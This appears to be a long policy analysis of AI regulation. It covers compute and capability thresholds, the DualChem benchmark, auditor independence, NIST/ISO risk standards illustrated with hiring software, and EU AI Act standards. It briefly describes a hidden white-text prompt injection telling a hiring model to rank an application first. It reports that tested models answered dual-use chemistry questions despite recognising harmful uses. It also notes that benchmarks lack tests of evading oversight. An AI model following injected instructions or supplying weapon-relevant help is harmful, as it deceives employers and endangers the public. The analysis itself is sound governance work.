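where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is just below the limit of 10²⁶ in the vetoed bill and in a draft federal bill, and nine times the 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. The developer can work this out before buying any computing time.

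But the number of calculations doesn't measure danger. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, an equally capable model would need only 10²⁵ calculations two years later. De Mooy adds that further training after the main run can change what a model can do at little cost. A model that is good at poetry can also have the same count as one that is good at writing attack code.

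A capability threshold measures something much closer to the danger, which is why the executive order uses one. But nobody can apply it until a model exists, and the result depends on how testers elicit the model's abilities. The order's threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

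Impact thresholds, such as the number of users, suit harms that grow with use, like bad medical advice given to millions of people. They take effect too late for a model that one attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. Thresholds based on a company's revenue or staff spare small firms paperwork, but a small firm can still build a dangerous model. The California report cautioned against relying on company size for this reason, and favoured computing power as a first filter alongside other measures. De Mooy reaches much the same conclusion.

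### Can a capability test work in law?

A sceptic could still object that nobody has shown how to connect a capability test to a legal duty. DualChem is a good test of this objection. It is a benchmark of dual-use chemistry, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, developed it with the US testing centre, by then called CAISSI, and published it on 28 October.

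FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 held-out questions, chosen by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level training. The questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, are realistic and ambiguous. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got 50% right, while the best got about 67%. Models often identified a possible harmful use of a question and answered it anyway. They weren't noticeably more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

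DualChem shows that the government can help make a held-out test on a sensitive subject and still tell the public a good deal about it. But the test has no legal threshold, and Scale's head of policy said that policy decisions were up to the government. A threshold would be difficult to choose because, with 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 3.8 points. A model that scored 67% could easily have a true score above or below a limit of 65%.

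Overall accuracy would also be the wrong thing to limit. Suppose 100 of the 600 questions are the most dangerous, and two models each get 402 right. The first answers 60 of the dangerous ones correctly and the second only 10. The second model is safer, and it is also more useful to ordinary chemists because it gets 78% of the other questions right, compared with 68% for the first. A rule based on the total would treat them the same. A better rule would score the dangerous questions separately, and setting it would require evidence on how much correct answers help a novice in practice.

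This evidence is thin, as the sceptic says. Legal limits on drivers' blood alcohol are based on studies comparing alcohol levels and crashes among large numbers of drivers. No such data link DualChem scores to chemical attacks, so a law banning every model above a certain score would be hard to defend. A law that used the score only to require further testing, as METR's template for smaller developers does, could be justified by much weaker evidence.

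The sceptic's case is weaker on legal powers. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already provides a mandate and a framework for evaluating AI more rigorously. Procurement is the simplest route because an agency can name a test in a contract, state the result it needs and refuse to pay for a model that falls short. The government's testing centre has agreed to support testing in federal procurement, so agencies wouldn't have to design every test themselves.

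But contracts apply only to what the government buys and can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model to everyone else. The action of 12 June shows that the government believed it had the power to stop such a release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the order remains undisclosed, which makes that belief hard to assess. In June, there was no public connection between a test result and the use of that power.

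### Who should do the checking?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

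The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A power grid operator could then check whether it qualifies, and a company the government turned down could point to the criteria it had met.

Outside assessors would probably catch technical errors, such as a test that fails because someone installed the model wrongly. They would be less likely to resist political pressure, since many work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The federation's proposals also wouldn't tell a developer where the threshold is. De Mooy's suggestions would do more to address both problems. She wants the categories of dangerous ability made public, a written reason for every decision and a right of appeal to another authority. She would also let the developer release the model if time ran out, unless the government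 invoked a specific legal power. This rule would put pressure on officials to finish, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model because the testers were short of staff.

Six of the companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. They have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

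Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that an auditor may have full access to a company and still produce nothing that helps anyone outside it. To check for dangerous abilities, an auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, enough time to get the model's best performance, and permission to publish the conclusion. The companies will also be hiring their own auditors, a conflict of interest that the federation's research centres would avoid.

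CAISI would be an obvious choice to check the auditors' work, since it has published its methods and margins of error before. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If that is true, the centre is not independent enough to contradict the White House about a particular model. Publishing the criteria would reduce the damage, because outsiders could then check the centre's decisions against them.

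## The NIST and ISO risk standards: a common vocabulary from developer to buyer

Most companies that use AI can't test a model the way a government can, so they depend on what their suppliers tell them. For example, a hotel chain might sort job applications with software that a vendor built on another company's language model. If the software turns away good candidates, the fault could lie in the model, the vendor's instructions to it, or the way the chain's recruiters use the results. None of the three companies knows enough to find the cause alone. NIST and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published four documents that give such companies common terms and procedures for sharing what they know.

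### Four documents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that makes or uses AI. It sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The hotel chain would govern by setting rules for using AI and deciding who can switch the software off. It would map by writing down what the software is for and whom it affects, including applicants who never see it. It would then measure how often the software rejects suitable people, and manage the problem by adding human checks or withdrawing the software. NIST expects most organisations to start with governing and mapping, make a first decision on whether to go ahead, and repeat the work as circumstances change.

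| Document | What it contains | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | Advice on managing AI risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Definitions of AI terms and roles | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for a company's AI management system | Yes |

ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general method of risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 certification requires a company's managers to set a policy, its staff to assess risks and justify any listed controls they leave out, and the company to audit itself and correct the problems it finds. These standards are separate from those with legal effect under the EU's AI Act.

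### Different words for the same things

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. If an update has a 5% chance of making the software reject 200 extra suitable applicants, multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 10 applicants. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so what counts as a risk depends on whose objectives are considered. A vendor that mainly wants to keep its customers could leave rejected applicants out of its calculations. ISO/IEC 42001 guards against this by requiring a separate assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society.

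The documents also use different names for the parties. NIST calls the hotel chain a deployer. In ISO/IEC 22989, the chain is an AI customer, the vendor is an AI provider and the rejected applicants are AI subjects. One company can have several roles. For example, the vendor is also a customer of the model's developer. NIST adapted some of its definitions from ISO's, but the two vocabularies differ enough that a contract should state which one it uses.

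### What a benchmark score left out

The vendor and the hotel chain could instead rely on the benchmark scores that developers already publish. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, asked 19 people in the United States how they used such scores. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Those in research generally accepted a higher score as progress. People in product and policy jobs used low scores to rule models out, but a high score rarely settled whether to use a model. One software developer reported never having seen anyone make a launch decision because of a benchmark.

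The participants' main complaint was that the questions had little to do with their work. A researcher on medical models had found that multiple-choice scores didn't reflect how the models performed in a clinic. Another participant asked whether a company should rely on models that all score between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark or wait for one that scores 95%. Many participants wrote their own tests, and one company checked its models' answers by hand.

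Nineteen interviews can't show how common these habits were. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but a better model doesn't make a test more relevant. Most of the interviewees in product jobs were building things with models, so their experience is closer to the vendor's than to the hotel chain's. The chain is even less likely to write a good test, because it didn't build the software.

### From the developer to the vendor

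Separate companies can build parts of one system only if they agree who does what and what each can expect from the others. Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this his main argument for AI standards in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026). Without such agreement, he writes, a single company would have to supply each whole system. He wants standards to cover performance, training data, testing methods, protection against attacks and the level of risk a supplier considers acceptable.

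The vendor first needs to know what data the model learned from. Yoo says that model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, usually contain too little information to show this. If the training data included few job applications in Spanish, the model may misjudge such applications. If much of the data came from other models, it probably contained few rare cases, so the software could do badly with applicants who have had unusual careers. The vendor also needs to know which details tend to occur together, because even if it deletes every applicant's sex, the model may still infer it from a gap in employment.

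In its framework, NIST tells companies to document the limits of a system's knowledge and to assess risks from other companies' software and data. A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has a reason to keep such records, because an auditor may ask for them.

The shared terms matter because ordinary technical words can mislead. Suppose the developer says it "validated" the model on job applications. In the ISO definition that NIST uses, validation means confirming with evidence that a product meets the requirements for a particular use. But in machine learning, validation data are often just the examples developers use to choose between versions of a model. The vendor could think the model had passed a test for hiring when the developer had only used the applications to pick the best version. ISO/IEC 22989 separates validation data from test data, which developers use to assess the final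 model, so the vendor can ask which kind the developer used.

Developers and vendors also need shared terms for attacks. An applicant could hide white text on a white page telling the model to rank the application first. The developer may have trained the model to resist such tricks, or may expect the vendor to filter them out. If each company relies on the other, neither will protect against the attack. In November, NIST (2026) published draft terms for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, to establish a common language. Yoo warns that describing defences in detail also helps attackers, so the developer might share the details only with vendors under contract.

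### From the vendor to the hotel chain

The vendor tells the hotel chain that its software is 90% accurate. The result comes from a test on 1,000 applications, 100 of them from people who could do the job:

| | Software accepts | Software rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 60 | 840 |

The software made the right decision for 900 of 1,000 people, but it rejected 40% of the suitable ones. Software that rejected everyone would also be 90% accurate, because only 100 of the people were suitable. For this reason, NIST advises companies to consider how often a system wrongly accepts or rejects people, and to test it on data that represent its expected use.

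The hotel chain also has to ask how the vendor decided who was suitable. If the vendor used past recruiters' decisions, the software scored well by imitating those decisions, including the mistakes. In the mapping section of its framework, NIST tells companies to document how they checked that a test measures what they want to know, and to specify what the system is for. Without a record of the system's purpose, the chain might choose its hotel managers with software that the vendor had tested only on cleaners' applications.

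Another ISO term is residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has tried to reduce it. If the vendor adds a human check of borderline cases and this cuts the number of suitable people missed from 40 to 25, those 25 are part of the residual risk. NIST wants companies to document this risk so that users know about it, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

Following Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, Yoo proposes deciding by comparing AI with what would happen without it, rather than with perfection. If the chain's recruiters miss 35 of the 100 suitable people when they work alone, software that misses 25 is an improvement. But an average can hide discrimination, as with the housing office's chatbot, so the chain should also check whether most of the 25 people the software misses are over 50.

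### After the sale

A model update can make the vendor's figures out of date, as it could for the housing office's chatbot. Applicants may also learn what the software rewards, or the labour market may change. Yoo gives the example of Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to buy houses it considered undervalued. The housing market changed unexpectedly during the pandemic, and Zillow ended the programme after losing more than $1 billion.

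NIST says that companies often check deployed systems through continued testing or monitoring. The hotel chain could start with the share of applicants the software accepts. If that share falls from 12% to 7% between two months with 500 applications each, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the chain can't tell from these figures whether the software or the applicants changed. It could find out by keeping a few hundred old applications and running them through the software again. If the results differ from last time, the applicants aren't the cause, and the vendor should ask the developer what it has updated.

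Missed candidates are harder to notice, because the chain never sees how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Recruiters could read 100 randomly chosen rejected applications each month. In the vendor's original test, 40 of the 880 rejected applicants were suitable, so recruiters should expect to find four or five. If they find 12, the chain has good reason to stop using the software until the vendor explains the difference.

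In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The proof extends the reasoning of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A vendor therefore shouldn't treat one successful security test as permanent protection.

It is still unclear who should do all this. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until this is settled, the hotel chain should make sure its contract specifies who watches for problems, who must tell whom about a model update and how quickly. Separate standards cover terms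 for reporting incidents.

### Why a supplier might keep quiet

Yoo thinks companies have good reasons to share information, because none wants to sell a product that works badly and the one that supplies the final product bears most of the liability. This argument is more convincing for faults that customers can see. The hotel chain will complain if the software crashes, but it may never notice that the software wrongly rejected some applicants, who rarely learn why they didn't get an interview.

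Developers also have reasons to keep information secret. Yoo reports that xAI has sued over a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. But providing the information takes a developer much less work than discovering it takes its customers. If 500 vendors each spent 40 hours finding out which languages a model handles badly, they would spend a total of 20,000 hours on something the developer could test once.

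A standard could assign this work to the developer, but Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful firms have shaped standards to burden competitors before. Yoo accepts that industry can capture standard-setting, but points out that it can capture governments too. He prefers voluntary standards because companies can drop ones that work badly, and he expects different industries to need different standards.

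Regulators can strengthen buyers' position with vendors. The OCC (2026), an American bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI that covers vendors, testing and performance monitoring. A bank that must answer an examiner's questions will ask its vendor the same questions, and will have a reason to choose another supplier if it gets no answers.

### When "AI" becomes "SI"

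The OCC uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in their official communications. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires can keep the old term. NIST has renamed its 2017 topic page *Super intelligence*, but the risk framework on that page still has "AI" in its name.

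This causes avoidable confusion, because many people understand superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human abilities. A vendor asked on a questionnaire whether its product contains "SI" could honestly answer no, even though it runs on a language model. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, so the two terms may not keep the same meaning.

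NIST is also revising the content of its framework, according to a notice on its *Executive Summary* (2023), a web excerpt from the framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current version has a category on workforce diversity, which the revision will presumably change. Its advice on harmful bias, which matters more for hiring software, is separate and could stay. A contract that refers to the framework should give the version number, or the hotel chain and the vendor could follow different texts.

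### Do the standards change behaviour?

Some large companies have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic followed in January 2025. But certificates alone don't show that a standard changed anything, because the companies that apply may already have been careful.

NIST promised in its 2023 framework to evaluate whether the framework works. In 2026 the agency published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a paper by the economist Julia Lane on how to measure the effects of formal AI standards. Lane found few evaluations of whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and she describes research on standards for emerging technologies as "even more scarce or nonexistent".

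Lane suggests that evaluators begin by writing down how a standard should lead to its goal. For a standard on testing hiring software, the experts' time is an input, committee work is an activity and the published document is an output. The outcomes begin when vendors adopt the standard, and the goal might be that employers miss fewer good applicants. Counting publications therefore isn't enough. Evaluators can look for signs of adoption in downloads, citations, surveys and companies' own documents, although a company can download a standard without using it.

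They then have to estimate what would have happened without the standard. One of the methods Lane recommends, difference in differences, compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A is the average result for companies that adopted the standard, C is the average for those that didn't, and 0 and 1 mark the times before and after. Suppose adopting vendors' software missed 40% of suitable applicants before the standard and 30% afterwards, while other vendors' software went from 45% to 38%. Adopters improved by 10 percentage points, but the others improved by 7 without the standard, so its estimated effect is a reduction of 3 points.

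This estimate is sound only if both groups would have improved equally without the standard. They might not have, because a vendor that adopts a standard may also be hiring more testers. Lane therefore wants adoption to depend on something other than the vendors' own choices. For example, if one state began requiring its suppliers to adopt the standard and a similar state didn't, evaluators could compare vendors in the two states. She also warns that a standard that works in one industry may not work in another, and that hiring software may need its own measures of error.

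Waiting for final results could take too long. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to produce returns, though she thinks answers could come sooner for AI because it moves quickly. An evaluator could get an early indication by checking whether vendors that adopt a standard give customers better records. Better records wouldn't prove that applicants benefit, but if the records haven't improved, there is little reason to expect that anything else has.

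### A certificate for a process

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that certification assesses how a company manages AI, not whether its products are safe. The hiring vendor could find that its software misses 40% of suitable people, decide that this is acceptable, document the decision and pass its audit. The certificate may not even cover the hiring software, since each certificate applies only to a stated part of a company's work. NIST says that using its own framework won't by itself give companies the right incentives.

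The reply is that a product test's result may no longer hold after the next model update. A vendor with a working management system should notice the change, know who has to act and have the old results for comparison. The hotel chain can't tell from a test score whether a vendor can do this.

Both points are right, so a buyer can reasonably require a certificate but shouldn't accept it as proof of safety. Buyers still lack a standard for the product itself. Yoo describes one for automated driving, published by the engineering association IEEE, which covers seven common traffic situations. It lists 23 attributes that people can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. A standard for hiring software could similarly specify which errors vendors must measure before a sale and which employers must watch for afterwards. Until one exists, the hotel chain could ask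 for a certificate that covers the hiring software, and for a new test on its own job applications whenever the model changes.

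## The EU AI Act: standards and testing rules with legal force

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help the hiring vendor win customers, but it doesn't create a legal presumption in the European Union. The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. The vendor will have to manage the software's risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Authorities can fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for failing to meet these duties.

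### From a general duty to a legal presumption

The Act describes these duties in broad terms. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but no article gives a percentage. The European Commission therefore asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard they publish against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a firm following the standard complies with the duties it covers.

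The presumption means the vendor does not have to prove that its own method is good enough. An authority can still act, but it must show that the software breaks the law even though the vendor followed the standard. The vendor may use another method instead, but then it must explain how that method satisfies the Act.

The Act lets most makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance before sale, without an outside inspection. If an authority investigates later, it can compare the maker's records with the specific requirements of a cited standard.

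### Risk management, from the Act to the draft

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider, the firm that puts a system on the market, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The draft standard for this duty is prEN 18228. Its contents, listed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, turn the article into a procedure:

| Article 9 of the Act | What prEN 18228 adds |
|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Separate steps for finding hazards and the situations in which they could cause harm, with examples |
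| Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A process for setting and updating the criteria, for each risk and for all of them together |
| Test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | A test plan, monitoring of the tests and a report |
| Keep the process up to date | A file of records, and steps for collecting and acting on information after the sale |

The draft, prEN 18228, also specifies which risks count and to whom, which ISO's general definition of risk does not. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Interference counts even if the person never notices it, which matters for applicants who don't learn why they were rejected. People can also count as vulnerable if their livelihood depends on the system's decisions.

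Suppose the vendor follows the draft and identifies a hazard: the model treats a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability. The harm occurs when the software unfairly rejects a parent returning to work. Before testing, the vendor decides to accept a difference of at most 2 percentage points between the rejection rates of suitable applicants with and without a gap. It tests the software on 200 applicants from each group and finds rejection rates of 30% and 27%. The difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the test can't show whether the software meets the criterion. To measure the difference to within 2 points, the vendor would need about 3,900 applicants in each group. It could have calculated this while planning the test, before paying for it.

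Under Article 9, if a larger test confirms the problem, the vendor should first change the design, for instance by hiding employment dates from the model. If some risk remains, the vendor should add safeguards such as a human check, and it must tell its customers what they need to know to use the software safely.

But the vendor chose the limit of 2 points. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A less careful vendor could choose 10 points and document its reasons. The medical device standard ISO 14971 leaves the same decision to manufacturers, but outside bodies inspect many medical devices before they go on sale. prEN 18228 has an annex on setting criteria for fundamental rights, and discrimination law applies whatever limit the vendor picks. Still, two vendors could follow the procedure equally well and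 sell software with very different error rates.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

In October 2025 the two bodies introduced emergency measures. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members vote and comment, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well in the enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. The governing board also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness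 Newsletter 11* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

Legislators then postponed the deadlines for companies. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed applying them only once standards and other aids were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* describes. The final law sets fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before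 the old deadline.

Fixed dates make planning easier. They also prevent a committee with company members from influencing when those companies' duties begin. But for the listed uses, legislators chose the latest date the Commission's proposal allowed, so firms get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

The main standards had reached these stages by December 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
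|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, with publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Record-keeping, transparency and human oversight | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| Others | Data, accuracy, cybersecurity and further subjects | In development |

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including written procedures and responsibilities. It doesn't seem to have used the shortcut, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed in June. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the standard came into force 50 weeks later, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The enquiry on prEN 18228 began on 7 May 2026, so at the same pace that standard would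 appear in late April 2027, a month later than planned. Companies would then have about seven months before the hiring rules apply, minus the time the Commission needs for its review. The enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* began three weeks after the one on prEN 18228.

### Working without a standard

If the standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway, and the vendor would have to work from the Act, the drafts and any published Commission guidance. The Commission can also write substitutes, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption. A firm that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Omnibus attributes the postponement partly to delays in these specifications and in guidance, so firms can't count on a substitute in time.

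Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system. If the cybersecurity standard is missing, for example, the manufacturer may have to pay an outside assessor even if it has followed all the others.

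National authorities would also have no agreed document to check against, so Spain's authority could accept a method of testing for bias that Finland's rejects.

The Omnibus also gives vendors a reason to launch early. If a system is on sale before the rules apply, the vendor can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A vendor could rush to release its hiring software in November 2027, for example. The exemption may not last long, because vendors often replace the language model inside their software, and an authority could well treat that as a significant change.

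### A code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have had separate duties since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Instead it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it. Developers that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard would give them the legal presumption of compliance.

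The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models. Their developers must assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity.

Internal validity means that a result reflects what the model did in the test, not a fault in the method. Contamination or a script that marks correct answers wrong can destroy it. External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Anthropic's planning trial had weak external validity because it took place only on paper. A result is reproducible if someone else can get it again with the same data, code and settings. The US testing centre's two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench show how difficult this can be even within one organisation.

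An evaluation has to meet all three conditions. Anyone can rerun the honesty test MASK, for instance, but its results are weak evidence of whether people could lose control of a model. The Code sets conditions for a good test instead of naming one, so it won't become outdated when models saturate a benchmark. But this also gives the developer more freedom to pick a convenient test, so someone has to check that choice.

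### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The Code also requires developers to decide how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might do this. For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. It states which protections each tier requires and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The developer may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

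In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches a tier when it succeeds half the time on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to protect it from theft by most attackers. METR chose the eight-hour threshold, since the Code doesn't prescribe one. Public models have since far exceeded that threshold on METR's own tasks, though few of those tasks involve cyberattacks. A developer that adopted this tier would therefore probably need a higher one by now.

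METR's example also includes quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles. If a developer went from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations without improving its methods, it would test the model three times along the way. The tests make it less likely that a model will pass a tier unnoticed during training.

These tiers resemble the if-then commitments that Anthropic and xAI wrote for themselves, and developers still choose where each tier begins. Unlike those commitments, the Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce these risks. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but no company can end a legal duty that way. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties with fines.

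### What developers must tell the next firm

The hiring vendor needs to know about the language model inside its software. The Act requires the model's developer to describe the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, how to build it into other products, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers that sign the Code record this information in a standard form and normally answer reasonable requests for more within 14 days.

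This would help the vendor find out whether the training data included many job applications in Spanish. But the Act's list of information for such firms doesn't include evaluation results. The Omnibus partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The vendor could ask for error rates by language, but a small vendor may still get little from a large developer, since the Act leaves the details to negotiation.

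The hotel chain could also acquire these duties by accident. If its staff start using an ordinary chatbot to sort applications, the chain can become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would then have to tell the chain about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing, unless the maker has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many makers will probably include this in their terms of use, and the chain would then have to test the chatbot without their help.

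### None of 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the many benchmark scores developers already publish could show that they had assessed the risks in the Code. The study covered six benchmarks, including MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and BBQ, a test of social bias. It compared each of their 194,955 questions with the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

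There were too many questions for people to read, so the researchers used a language model to sort them. They first labelled 597 questions by hand and tested three models on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automating AI research, which are abilities central to a loss of control. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. By contrast, an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up.

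Even the subjects that appear well covered are tested less than the totals suggest. The study counted wrong answers to MMLU's factual questions as made-up answers, though a model may just lack the information. It reports that 88% of all the questions it examined bear on harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these concern made-up answers or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

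The check covered 597 questions, too few to detect very rare subjects reliably. Even if the sample contained no questions on evading oversight, up to about 0.5% of all the questions, or nearly 1,000, could still concern it. That many are unlikely in school exams and general-knowledge quizzes, so the zeros are probably correct for these six benchmarks. The total number of questions is less impressive than it sounds, because MMLU's scored test has about 14,000 questions and the 115,700 in the study apparently include nearly 100,000 practice questions.

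The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of programming and mathematics, although programming is a large part of AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which their own survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, in April 2025. Caban (2026) therefore overstates the result in *Measurement Without Validity* by repeating it as though it covered every public benchmark.

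Regulators can still use the narrower conclusion that a developer can't meet the Code by reporting its scores on popular question sets, however many questions they contain. Prandi and colleagues recommend combining benchmarks with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to make a model misbehave and monitoring after release.

### Who should write the rules?

Harmonised standards give private committees an unusual role in law. CEN and CENELEC must make discretionary choices about how AI systems should protect fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of whether a dataset is "representative", which can be a mathematical, legal and moral question at once. Industry leads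 the standards bodies and already employs most people with the necessary technical knowledge. Membership fees and opaque procedures discourage others from taking part.

Finished standards can cost hundreds of pounds and often refer to others that also cost money. The draft of prEN 18228 is also for sale, so a rejected applicant who wants to know what the vendor should have checked would have to buy it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest required the release of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law.

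The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It objected that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of participants or the minutes of meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. Anjinho (2026), the current Ombudswoman, cited the court's ruling in a letter asking whether the Commission has the legal means to demand more openness. On 27 November she called on the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

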